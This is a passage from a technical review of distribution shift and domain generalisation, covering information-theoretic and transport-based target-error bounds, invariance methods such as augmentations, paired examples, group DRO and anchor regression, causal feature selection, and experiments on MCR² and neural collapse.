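A representation can fail because it has lost information about the label or because the head interprets it wrongly in the target. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, separate the two. They measure error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's probabilities q, and show that

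target error ≤ I_T(X;Y|Z) + KL(P_T(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z)),

with equality if the encoder adds no randomness. The first term is the information loss, which is what the input could still say about the label once Z is known. The second is the latent error, the difference between the head's probabilities and the correct ones for the target representation.

For the two-feature model, this gives the same split as the earlier analysis of cross-entropy. The table shows both terms, in nats, after a reversal from δ = 0.01, with the head fitted to the source.

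| What the encoder records | Information loss | Latent error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S only | 0.06 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A head with no information does better than the S-encoder's head because it gives each label a probability of 50%, so it is never confidently wrong.

Maximising the IB's label term, I(Z;Y), minimises the information loss in the source. Federici and colleagues expect this to reduce the loss in the target too, because the same features are usually informative in both. It does not constrain the latent error in the target.

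Their lower bound shows when no head can avoid errors. Let t record whether an example comes from the source or the target, and let α be the smaller of the two shares. For any model that predicts from X,

source error + target error ≥ I(Y;t|X) / (1 − α).

The numerator measures concept shift, which is how much information an example's origin adds about its label when X is already known. For instance, a researcher might train a model to predict cholesterol from blood pressure using only patients who complained of chest pain. If these patients have higher cholesterol than others with the same blood pressure, even a model that fits them perfectly will overestimate cholesterol in the general population.

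The two-feature model has no concept shift when both features are available, because C determines the label. If the model receives only S, the concept shift is 0.64 nats for equal shares of source and target data. The total latent error is then at least 1.27 nats for any head. A head that always predicts 50% reaches this minimum, while the source-optimal head has an error of 4.50 nats.

When the input has concept shift, the encoder can reduce the latent error only by discarding some information that is useful in the source. Federici and colleagues object to using the information bottleneck for this because it discards information without using any data about environments. In the two-feature model, discarding S keeps the concept shift at zero, while discarding C raises it to 0.64 nats.

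### Adding a divergence to generalisation bounds

Extending Xu and Raginsky's bound to a different target distribution adds a Kullback–Leibler term. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves such a bound for meta-learning, in which a learner uses many tasks to prepare for new ones. With a single task and n training examples, the expected gap between target and training loss is at most

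√{2R² [I(W;D)/n + KL(P_S ‖ P_T)]},

with I(W;D) and R as in Xu and Raginsky's bound. The first term shrinks as n grows, provided that I(W;D) grows more slowly than n. The second is the same for a thousand examples as for a million.

For error rates, R is ½. The change from δ = 0.01 to 0.05 produces a divergence of 0.025 nats, so the bound allows a gap of about 11 percentage points even with unlimited data. The S-encoder's actual gap is 4 points. A reversal produces a divergence of 4.50 nats, which gives a bound of 150 points. An error rate cannot rise by more than 100 points, so the bound is uninformative for any divergence of 2 nats or more.

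This divergence can also be infinite when the shift is harmless. If mismatched inputs occur in 1% of source cases and never in the target, KL(P_S ‖ P_T) is infinite, even though the S-encoder's error falls from 1% to zero.

Liu derives a separate bound for a learner that trains on a broad set of tasks and is then applied to only a subset of them. This bound replaces the persistent divergence with a conditional mutual information. Adding training tasks helps little if few of them resemble the target tasks, and it can make the bound larger.

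The information bottleneck limits I(X;Z), but this does not directly control either I(W;D) or the divergence. If the encoder is fixed in advance, one can calculate the divergence over pairs of code and label instead of pairs of input and label. The divergence then falls to zero for the C-encoder but stays at 4.50 nats for the S-encoder.

### Estimating the bound from data

A bound is easier to use if one can estimate its terms. The usual measure of concept shift fails when the source and target supports do not overlap, so *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) compares nearby inputs instead of identical ones.

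They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move the source inputs so that their distribution matches that of the target. The average distance moved, plus a small entropy term that makes the solution unique, measures covariate shift, S_cov. The solution also pairs source inputs with target inputs, and the average difference between the label distributions within these pairs measures concept shift, S_cpt. The bound is

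L_T(h) ≤ L_S(h) + c₁S_cov + c₂S_cpt.

Here L is the expected loss. The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how quickly the loss can change with the input and with the label, so both the predictor and the loss must have limited steepness. The bound applies to regression and classification, and it allows noisy labels.

For the S-encoder under reversal, the two distributions of codes are identical, so S_cov is zero if we ignore the entropy term. The label probabilities at each code change by 0.98. With absolute loss, c₂ is 1 and the bound is again 99%.

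Estimating S_cpt requires labels from the target. With those labels, one can also measure the target error directly, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how much of the problem comes from each kind of shift. Label noise can also appear as concept shift in the estimate. If δ is 0.01 in both environments, the true shift for the S-encoder is zero, but the labels of two examples with the same code still differ about 2% of the time. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the input determines the label and is otherwise limited by the unavoidable prediction error.

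They tested the bound on a competition dataset of 9,000 enzyme mutations, where the task was to predict the temperature at which each enzyme loses its structure. They trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and large concept shifts accounted for the poor generalisation. The bound also followed the test error closely on Colored MNIST, where they applied it to a network's 128-dimensional representation. It was much looser on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where the representation had 2,048 dimensions, but it still rose and fell with the error in each run.

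A representation objective affects every term in this bound, because the encoder determines what information the codes contain and how far apart they are. But a good IB or MCR² score on source data does not limit S_cov or S_cpt.

### Treating environments as a random sample

Other bounds assume that the source environments are a random sample from a population of environments, and limit the average error over that population instead of the worst-case error. Gouk and co-workers derived such a bound from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds the geometry of the representation space to this approach.

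Their bound on the gap between average target loss and training loss includes two complexity terms, one for differences between environments and one for differences between examples. It also includes a term for the limited number of examples and another for the limited number of environments. Their concentration inequality gives a value for the last of these,

2 √[(C − 1) log(2/q) / (mK)],

where m is the number of source environments and q is the chosen probability of exceeding this value. C is the largest average squared density ratio between an allowed environment and the average environment, and K is a positive lower limit on the curvature of the representation space.

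With C = 2, K = 1 and q = 5%, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 1,500 source environments. With only three environments, the term is 2.2, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. A smaller C or a larger K would reduce the number of environments needed.

The bound also assumes covariate shift in the representation, meaning that the same code has the same label in every environment. This assumption rules out the S-encoder's failure. C would not detect that failure, because it depends only on how often each code occurs. The S-encoder's codes are equally common in every environment, so C takes its lowest possible value, 1, even if the labels reverse.

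Wang and colleagues tested two predictions of their theory on PACS and two other image collections, Office-Home and Digits-DG. They used representations on spheres, so they could change the curvature by changing the radius. The gap between test and training error was usually smaller when the curvature was higher or when there were more source environments. Neither pattern was clear when photographs were the target in PACS. They did not compare the numerical value of the bound with the actual gap.

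A compact representation may lower the complexity terms because it gives the head fewer patterns to fit. But the curvature condition conflicts with the class separation that MCR² rewards. The condition requires that probability can move gradually between parts of the representation through codes that actually occur. If each class occupies an isolated cluster, no codes occur between the clusters, so K cannot be positive.

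## Where evidence of a stable relationship can come from

A bound on the target error is useful only with evidence that the shift is small for the chosen representation. IB and MCR² scores do not provide this evidence, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as a transformation known not to change the label or knowledge of what causes the label.

### What a representation needs under covariate shift

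Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, work out which encoders are safe in an idealised setting. They assume unlimited source data and an unrestricted head, and they judge an encoder by the worst of the heads that are optimal on the source. They also assume that the best prediction for an input is the same wherever that input occurs, and that every environment contains inputs for each possible best prediction. An encoder is then optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

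- One head on Z predicts as well, in every environment, as the best possible predictor from X.
- Z has the same support in every environment.

In the two-feature model, the C-encoder meets both conditions. The S-encoder uses the same two codes in every environment, so its support never changes, but no head can recover the label from S without error. An encoder that records both features is safe if all four inputs occur in every environment. But if δ is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, its target codes never occur in the source, so a source-optimal head can give them any label.

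Checking the condition on the head requires labels from every environment, including the target. Ruan and colleagues prove that some knowledge of the target is unavoidable. If a representation is chosen from source data alone, then for every target outside the source's support on which it beats a constant representation, there are many on which it does strictly worse. The result does not cover targets whose inputs all occur in the source. For those targets, under the paper's assumptions, source labels identify the best prediction for every input.

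They also tested whether the encoder needs target information, using the four image styles of PACS. To approximate the head that does worst on the target among those optimal on the source, they added wrongly labelled target images to the head's training data. The average log-likelihood on the target, where 0 is perfect, was −0.8 when the encoder had trained on all four styles and −4.2 when it had not seen the target style. The second result is worse than guessing evenly among the seven classes, which gives −1.9.

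### Augmentations that hide the environment

Target information can come indirectly from augmentations. An augmentation A is a randomly transformed version of an input, such as a rotated copy of a photograph or a caption for it. Ruan and colleagues show that an encoder can be optimal without any labels if it maximises I(A;Z) while keeping the support of Z the same in every environment. The augmentation must preserve the information that determines the label, and it must be domain-agnostic, which means that every environment has the same set of possible augmentations. Rotation usually fails the second requirement because a rotated sketch is still a sketch. A caption such as "a dog" can meet it because the caption could describe either a sketch or a photograph.

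Compression has a role here. One of their practical objectives minimises

−I(A;Z) + λ I(X;Z),

which is the information bottleneck with the augmentation in place of the label. If captions name only the animal, the charge for retained information removes the background. If they say "a cow in a meadow", the background helps to predict the caption and the encoder has a reason to keep it. CLIP's poor accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group would fit this explanation, but does not establish it.

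The guarantee applies only to exact optima. If all the captioned photographs came from places where the background almost always matched the animal, an encoder that captured the background instead of the animal would still score close to the best. The range of images therefore matters as well as the captions. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Few users could afford to repeat that training, but they can reuse the trained model.

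The table gives target accuracies on four datasets from DomainBed, a standard benchmark for testing models in new environments. The domain bottleneck penalises the representation for containing information about an image's environment. The last column is for an encoder that was also trained on the target.

| Dataset | ERM | CLIP | CLIP with domain bottleneck | With target data as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
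| PACS | 86.7% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Office-Home | 66.4% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| DomainNet | 41.3% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 66.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0% | 36.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |

Most of the gain comes from CLIP, and the bottleneck adds between 0.4 and 3.7 points. A smaller CLIP model with the same architecture as the ERM network reached 92.0% on PACS with the bottleneck, so size alone does not explain the gain. Ruan and colleagues think CLIP's training data did not cover TerraIncognita's camera-trap photographs of animals. DINO, a model trained with standard augmentations, reached only 76.1% on PACS with the bottleneck, but its training images also differed from CLIP's. Ruan and colleagues also used target accuracy to choose training settings, which is a form of target information.

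### Pairs that differ only in the environmental feature

An invariant pair consists of two inputs that share what matters for the label and differ in something that should not affect the prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that paired interventions or known label-preserving transformations may help to establish the stability that MCR² does not guarantee. In the two-feature model, suppose that both members of each pair must have the same representation:

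f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) = f(1, 1).

The S-encoder violates both equations, so the constraint excludes it however small δ is. Every remaining encoder depends on C alone. Each class then has a single code across all environments, so class-conditional stability is exact and a fixed head has the same error in every environment.

Here the pairs establish stability, but a constant encoder also satisfies the equations, so the MCR² score is useful for separating the classes. With one code per class, the score is positive only if the two codes differ. Any positive score, even one far from the optimum, then guarantees that a source-optimal head makes no errors in any environment.

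The pairs have to cover the relevant variation. If only cows appear in pairs, an encoder can give camels on grass the same code as all cows and put camels on sand in an orthogonal direction. At δ = 0.01, this encoder reaches 98% of the best MCR² score, and its error rises from 0.5% to 49.5% after reversal.

### Transformations that change the label

A transformation may also change the label, as when an image editor replaces the background and damages the animal's outline. The table shows what happens if all pairs contain the same mistake. It assumes δ = 0.01 and the most accurate remaining encoder, with a head fitted to the source.

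| What differs within each pair | What the encoder can record | Source error | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | C | 0% | 0% |
| C only | S | 1% | 99% |
| Both | Whether C and S match | 50% | 50% |

If both features differ, the fault shows up immediately in the source error. When only C differs, the source error looks good even though the constraint has enforced the wrong invariance. Asking people to label both members of a sample of pairs would expose either mistake. If the equality is exact, a collection that mixes the first two types of pair forces all four inputs onto one code.

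In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) handle imperfect pairs by analysing all the pairs together. They take fixed features from a pretrained network and compute the covariance matrix of the feature differences within pairs. They then remove the few directions in which these differences vary most and fit a predictor to the remaining features. Suppose the features are C and S, and a share q of pairs differs only in C while the rest differ only in S. The covariance matrix then has q and 1 − q on its diagonal. If q is below ½, S has the larger variance, so removing one direction removes S. By contrast, a penalty on differences in prediction within pairs would discourage the use of both features.

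Their bound on the target risk assumes that some linear projection of the features has a stable relationship with the label. If the method removes the right number of directions, the part of the bound due to finite, noisy pairs shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. This part grows with the noise relative to the weakest variation in the pairs. A separate term accounts for changes in the distribution of the stable features, and more pairs do not reduce it.

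On versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the method raised average target accuracy for all eight training objectives that Bai and colleagues tried. In 15 of 16 comparisons, it beat a consistency penalty that used the same pairs. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, combining pairs for both gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either type alone.

Making pairs can take a lot of work. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) instead matches examples in existing data to imitate an intervention on the environmental feature. This still requires examples of the unusual combinations, and at δ = 0.001 a thousand photographs contain about one.

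If the environmental feature is known and easy to isolate, one can remove it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a model trained on 500 grey images from Colored MNIST reached 82.0% accuracy in the new environment, compared with 69.0% for ERM on coloured images. With 2,000 images, the accuracies were 93.0% and 90.0%, so knowing to remove colour helped most in that experiment when data was scarce.

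Theory can also show how strong an augmentation should be. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss on the original distribution. The bound contains the distance between the original and augmented data, the information the model retains about its training examples, and the model's sensitivity to the choice of augmentations. All three depend on the largest distance an augmentation can move an input. Moderate augmentation works best, because small movements regularise little and large ones distort the data.

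This analysis does not cover a new environment, and distance does not show whether the label has changed. In the two-feature model, flipping S moves the input exactly as far as flipping C. Bouyahia and colleagues also cite earlier findings that augmentation can amplify biases in the data and raise accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others. A rise in average accuracy could hide such damage, so a user should check the accuracy of each class.

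### Group labels and worst-group training

A group is a combination of a label and an environmental attribute, such as cows on sand. Worst-group training, often called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest average loss among the groups instead of the average loss over all examples. It requires someone to identify the attribute and record it for the training examples.

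If the inputs within each group keep the same distribution and only the group frequencies q_g change, then

target error = Σ_g q_g × error_g ≤ max over g of error_g.

The S-encoder's head is wrong on every mismatched example, so its worst-group error is 100%, however rare those examples are. The C-encoder's worst-group error is zero. Group labels can therefore be used to detect a failure that does not show up in the average source error or the coding score.

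The groups must be defined using the attribute. If they are instead whole environments with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the S-encoder's worst-group error is only 2%.

Small groups make the error hard to estimate. Among 10,000 photographs with δ = 0.001, each mismatched group has about five examples. A classifier that gets all five right could still have an error of up to 45% on that group, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 examples, all classified correctly. Some groups may be absent, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out, and then there is no group loss to minimise.

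The guarantee also fails if an unrecorded attribute changes or if inputs change within a group, such as when the new site has snow. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, group-aware methods suit Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity portraits) because the misleading signals in these datasets are simple and shift strongly. Subtle shifts in many dimensions, which the paper associates with DomainBed, are harder for these methods.

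### Unlabelled target data

Unlabelled inputs from the target are usually easier to obtain than labels. They can show whether the target contains inputs that the source lacks, and they can be used to estimate the density ratio. In the two-feature model, they also reveal a reversal, but not which feature still agrees with the label. Under covariate shift, labelled source examples of all four inputs are enough to identify that feature. If the source contains no mismatched inputs, however, both features fit the source data equally well.

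Training an encoder to match the source and target distributions does not establish which relationships are stable either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that such methods often align misleading attributes instead of the features that determine the label, and some did worse than ERM in its experiments. The paper's method trains a classifier for a range of plausible target distributions. The paper reports that, with very few unlabelled target examples, this method improved accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

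A few labelled examples from the target distribution can reveal a large failure. Ten chosen at random are enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 99%, but far too few to tell 1% from 5%.

### Observed sources of variation

Sometimes the data records what makes environments differ, such as the hospital, the date or the batch. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, call such a variable an anchor, A. It comes from outside the system, so neither the features nor the label affects it. Their method predicts Y by a linear function Xb and divides the residual Y − Xb into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder. It minimises

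E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(part predictable from A)²].

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ makes the residual depend less on the anchor.

For example, suppose a patient's condition Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and a scanner reads X = Y + A, where A is independent of Y and is +1 at one hospital and −1 at another, equally common one. The objective becomes (1 − b)² + γb², so the best coefficient is b = 1/(1 + γ). Least squares gives b = ½ and a source error of 0.5, but its error is 6.5 at a hospital whose scanner adds 5. With γ = 25, the source error rises to 0.93, while the error at the new hospital is only 0.96. A predictor that ignores the scanner has an error of 1 at every hospital, so protecting against a shift this large removes nearly all of the reading's predictive value.

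In a linear model, the minimised objective equals the largest expected error over shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes how to code discrete environments as anchors. The anchor may affect the label and hidden variables directly, which older instrumental-variable methods do not allow. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that, as a result, the data no longer identify the causal coefficients.

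The guarantee covers offsets added in directions that the anchor moved. It does not cover a correlation reversal, which changes a coefficient. Leaving out one hospital at a time during training can reveal problems with shifts outside the guarantee if the hospitals already differ in the relevant way.

### Causes and effects of the label

Causal knowledge can justify a stability assumption without data from the target. Invariant causal prediction assumes that the process that produces the label from its direct causes is the same everywhere. Under this assumption, the distribution of the label given all those causes stays the same however much the features change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that in a linear causal model, predicting with the causal coefficients gives the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily strong interventions on the features. But it can be much less accurate than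 least squares when the shift is mild.

The direction of causation determines which relationship is stable. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) considers an unobserved variable U whose distribution differs between environments. If U affects the features and the features cause the label, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same, which is called covariate shift. If U affects only the label and the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, P(X|Y) stays the same, so class-conditional stability holds for every encoder, although class frequencies may change. If U affects both the features and the label directly, it is a hidden confounder, and both relationships can change.

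The relationship between a label and a feature it causes can still change between environments. In the two-feature model, S could be a symptom that doctors at one hospital record differently. Someone has to know that the process that produces the feature also stays the same across environments. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) expresses this knowledge as a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the processes that may differ between environments. For Colored MNIST, the diagram marks the process that assigns colour. The method then looks for the classifier with the best worst-case performance over the environments consistent with the diagram and the source data, so its guarantee can fail if the diagram leaves a differing process unmarked.

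### Causal predictors on tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal knowledge helps models generalise. They trained about 42,000 models on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select a set of features that almost certainly cause the label and a broader set that arguably do. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as clear causes and hypertension as an effect.

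Models trained on all the features were the most accurate in both the original and the new environments in all 16 tasks, within statistical error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to the new environments than models trained on only the causal features. Adding features that are effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such features. Methods designed to find invariant relationships, including IRM, REx and a version of IRM with an information bottleneck penalty, did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

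The causal feature sets were sometimes far smaller than the full sets, with five features against 7,491 in two hospital tasks. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The study therefore tests the causal knowledge people actually have, not a complete set of causes. Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory but suggest that such data rarely meets the theory's assumptions.

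Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many features classified as causal had unstable relationships with the label, while many classified as non-causal had stable ones. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race showed large concept shifts. They infer that the classification was wrong or that hidden variables confounded the relationships.

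They illustrate the point with the model

y = ax + s b·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1 and b·r has variance v, a predictor that uses only x has an error of 1 + s²v. A predictor that uses everything has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²v. Using everything is therefore better as long as s stays above ½. At s = −1, the errors are 1 + v and 1 + 4v, and the causal predictor wins. The calculation depends only on how stable the coefficients are, so calling x causal helps only if it is good evidence of stability.

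Reddy and colleagues attribute the tabular results to hidden confounding. In their simulation, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM, REx and group DRO make a similar error. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, recovers the positive slope, and adding a feature that carries information about the confounder improves predictions further. In this case, removing everything that differs between environments would discard information that the predictor needs.

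Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation. If environments differ only in how often each input occurs, and every input has positive probability in each, the best predictor in one environment is best in all of them. Good models that use all the features may come close to it. This reasoning requires P(Y|X) to be the same in every environment when X is the full input.

### Which assumption each kind of information supports

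| Information | Assumption that it can support | Check that could expose a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-agnostic augmentations, such as captions | A representation can keep the label information and have the same support everywhere | Try to predict the environment from the augmentation |
| Pairs or label-preserving transformations | Class-conditional stability under the variation that they cover | Have people label a sample of both members, and test on other kinds of variation |
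| Group labels | The error within each group stays the same when group frequencies change | Measure the error in every group, with its uncertainty |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Support overlap and a limit on the density ratio of the inputs | Label a few target examples |
| Observed anchors | Shifts are offsets of limited size in directions already observed | Leave out one environment at a time |
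| Knowledge of all the label's causes | P(Y given its causes) is stable | Compare fitted relationships across source environments |
| Knowledge that the label causes the features by a fixed process | P(X given Y) is stable | Compare each class's features across source environments |

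## Checking the claim on trained networks

A guarantee has to cover every encoder that scores well on the objective, even though a user has only the one that training produced. Experiments can show how trained encoders behave in a new environment. To draw conclusions about the objective, researchers have to separate its effect from those of the architecture, the tuning and the test data.

### What a fair comparison needs

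The natural baseline is a network trained by ERM. It should have the same architecture, starting weights and image augmentations as the network under test, and the experimenter should try the same number of hyperparameter settings for both. Otherwise, an apparent gain may come from pretraining or a longer hyperparameter search.

Results also vary with random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Suppose accuracy on the worst group has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. With five runs per method, a difference of less than about 4 points between the averages could easily be due to chance.

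The experimenter also has to choose the learning rate, the weight of each term and when to stop training. Ruan and colleagues used labelled target data for this in their CLIP experiments, which gives a method information it would not have in use. Choosing by source accuracy avoids this but can favour the wrong model. In the version of Colored MNIST with flipped labels, a classifier that uses only the colour has a source accuracy of 85%, higher than the digit alone can reach, so it would be chosen even though it fails on the target data.

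Label noise can make this problem worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that, on Colored MNIST, networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower target accuracy when many were. The same reversal occurred on Functional Map of the World, a satellite image dataset, when networks fitted the noisy labels completely, but not when training stopped earlier. Accuracy on a source environment left out of training, or on the worst group in labelled source data, is a better criterion if the source data include the relevant variation.

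The experimenter should report accuracy separately for each combination of label and environmental feature. Testing a claim about one term of an objective also requires an ablation, which compares training with and without that term while everything else stays the same. The experimenter should record each encoder's coding score, because a network that fails with a low score doesn't contradict the claim that a high score is sufficient.

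### Refitting the head to find out what the encoder kept

If the source head fails in the target, the encoder may have discarded the stable feature, or it may have kept it while the head relied on something else. Training a new head on the same encoder can distinguish the two cases, but only with suitable data. The table shows accuracies in the two-feature model, where C is the stable feature and S is the environmental one. The source data have δ = 0.01 and the reversed data have δ = 0.99. In the balanced data, S agrees with the label half the time.

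| What the encoder records | Source head on reversed data | New head on reversed data | New head on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S only | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Both, but the source head uses S | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With reversed data, the new head for the S-encoder swaps the two labels, so its high accuracy doesn't show whether the encoder captures C. Balanced data remove this shortcut. A similar problem arises in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), where a reference model had exceptionally high test accuracy only because it relied on the reversed correlation in the test environment.

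In 2022, Kirichenko and co-workers used this kind of refitting, called last-layer retraining, as a remedy. They found that ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds often retain enough information about the bird that a new head fitted to balanced examples does much better on the difficult groups. This does not guarantee that the source head will generalise, because the remedy needs labelled examples of the unusual combinations.

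Low accuracy after refitting is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have lost the stable feature or stored it in a form that a linear head cannot decode. The earlier encoder, which gave each animal its own line and used the sign for the background, would fail with a linear head even on balanced data. Fitting a more flexible head as well would show that this encoder had kept the feature.

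### MCR² on Waterbirds

Zhou and colleagues motivate their theory with an experiment on Waterbirds, using training data in which 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from random initial weights with MCR² as the only objective. The network produced unit-length codes with 128 dimensions. They then fitted a logistic-regression head to the codes of the training images and tested it on images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

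| Test group | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 2,255 | 57.07% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 10.90% |
| Both groups combined | 2,897 | 46.84% |

They point out that the combined accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but combined accuracy depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8% on the same images while getting every waterbird wrong. If the two groups counted equally, the network's accuracy would be 34.0%.

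The separate accuracies are stronger evidence that the network used the background. It labelled 43% of the landbirds "waterbird" but only 11% of the waterbirds, so its accuracies were 57% and 11%, which add up to 68%. For a classifier that ignores the background and does better than chance, the two accuracies add up to more than 100%. Sampling error is only about 2 points in each group, far too little to explain the difference. If the network ignored the background, it would therefore have to be worse than chance at recognising birds, which is unlikely for a head fitted to correctly labelled training data. This argument assumes that the birds in these two groups otherwise look like the rest of their class.

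How much the network relied on the background is less clear. The figures fit a classifier that ignores the bird and labels 43% of images with water and 11% of images with land as "waterbird". It would get 89% of landbirds on land and 43% of waterbirds on water right. Accuracy on these two matched groups would test this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues report only the mismatched groups. If the network classified well over 43% of waterbirds on water correctly, it would have to be using the bird too.

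The low accuracy on waterbirds may have a second cause. The test set has 3.5 times as many mismatched landbirds as mismatched waterbirds. If the training set has a similar imbalance, a head trained to minimise average loss will tend to predict "landbird" whenever the codes are uninformative.

Zhou and colleagues also made saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the representation. In the maps for one training image per class, the representation is more sensitive to parts of the background than to much of the bird. The maps are calculated from the encoder's outputs, not the head's prediction, so they don't show which changes in the representation the head uses.

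The experiment has no ERM baseline, so it does not show that MCR² caused the failure. An ordinary network trained from scratch on the same images might have done just as badly. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, ERM did worse than chance when an extreme artificial correlation reversed in the test environment. Methods designed for new environments did better than ERM in that test, but still far worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

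The results also come from a single documented random seed, so they give no estimate of the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues did not use the validation images, and the settings they list are their training script's defaults, so a tuned version of MCR² might do better. Their code doesn't select a stopping point by test accuracy, which avoids one common source of bias.

### Did the network achieve a good coding score?

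The experiment would be more informative about the guarantee if it included the coding score the network reached. With 5% mismatches, an encoder that uses only the background may not come close to the optimum.

Consider an idealised version with two equally common classes and the experiment's 128 dimensions and precision of ε = 1. An encoder that uses only the bird, and spreads each class evenly over its own 64 dimensions, scores

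32 log(4/3) ≈ 9.21.

An encoder that does the same with the background has 95% of each class in one half of the space and 5% in the other. Its score is

32 log[4/(2.9 × 1.1)] ≈ 7.24,

about 21% lower. The near-optimum theorem makes this gap small by making mismatches rare, and 5% is not rare enough here. If training did produce such an encoder, the explanation would have to involve which features the network found easy to learn, as in the analyses of gradient descent, as well as the objective.

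Another difficulty is that the experiment calculated the score on batches of 128 images, and 128 codes in 128 dimensions can all point in nearly unrelated directions. Codes chosen at random, regardless of the bird, score zero over the whole distribution. But in a batch with 64 images of each class, I(Z;Y) does not enter the calculation, and such codes still score about 5.5. Random codes score about 8.8 when each class is confined to its own half of the space. An encoder can therefore get much of the available score by spreading images apart, even if it learns nothing about the classes. Larger batches or fewer dimensions would reduce this effect.

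In the experiment, one network trained with MCR² failed badly on unusual backgrounds. This result does not show whether MCR² does worse than ERM, or whether an encoder with a nearly optimal score would fail in the same way.

### Neural collapse and new classes

Research on neural collapse examines compact classes in a more controlled way. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compare layers with different degrees of collapse. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet photo classes and tested them on eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, aircraft and pets.

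Their networks have an encoder followed by two extra layers, called the projector. A term in the training loss discourages collapse in the encoder by pushing each output away from its nearest neighbour, while the projector's fixed weights encourage collapse. The table compares the encoder and projector of the same trained network. A lower collapse measure means that the examples of each class lie closer together. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the other datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

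| Network and layer | Collapse measure | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

In all three architectures, the more collapsed layer transfers worse but detects unfamiliar images better. Tight classes leave more room between them, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to fall outside every class. But collapse also removes differences within a class that could help distinguish new classes.

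However, the two layers differ in depth and training as well as in collapse, so the table does not isolate the effect of collapse. The differences are smaller when the complete method is compared with ordinary networks. It lowered transfer error from 49.54% to 41.85% for VGG17 and from 49.42% to 47.72% for ResNet-18, but only from 52.68% to 52.63% for ViT-Tiny.

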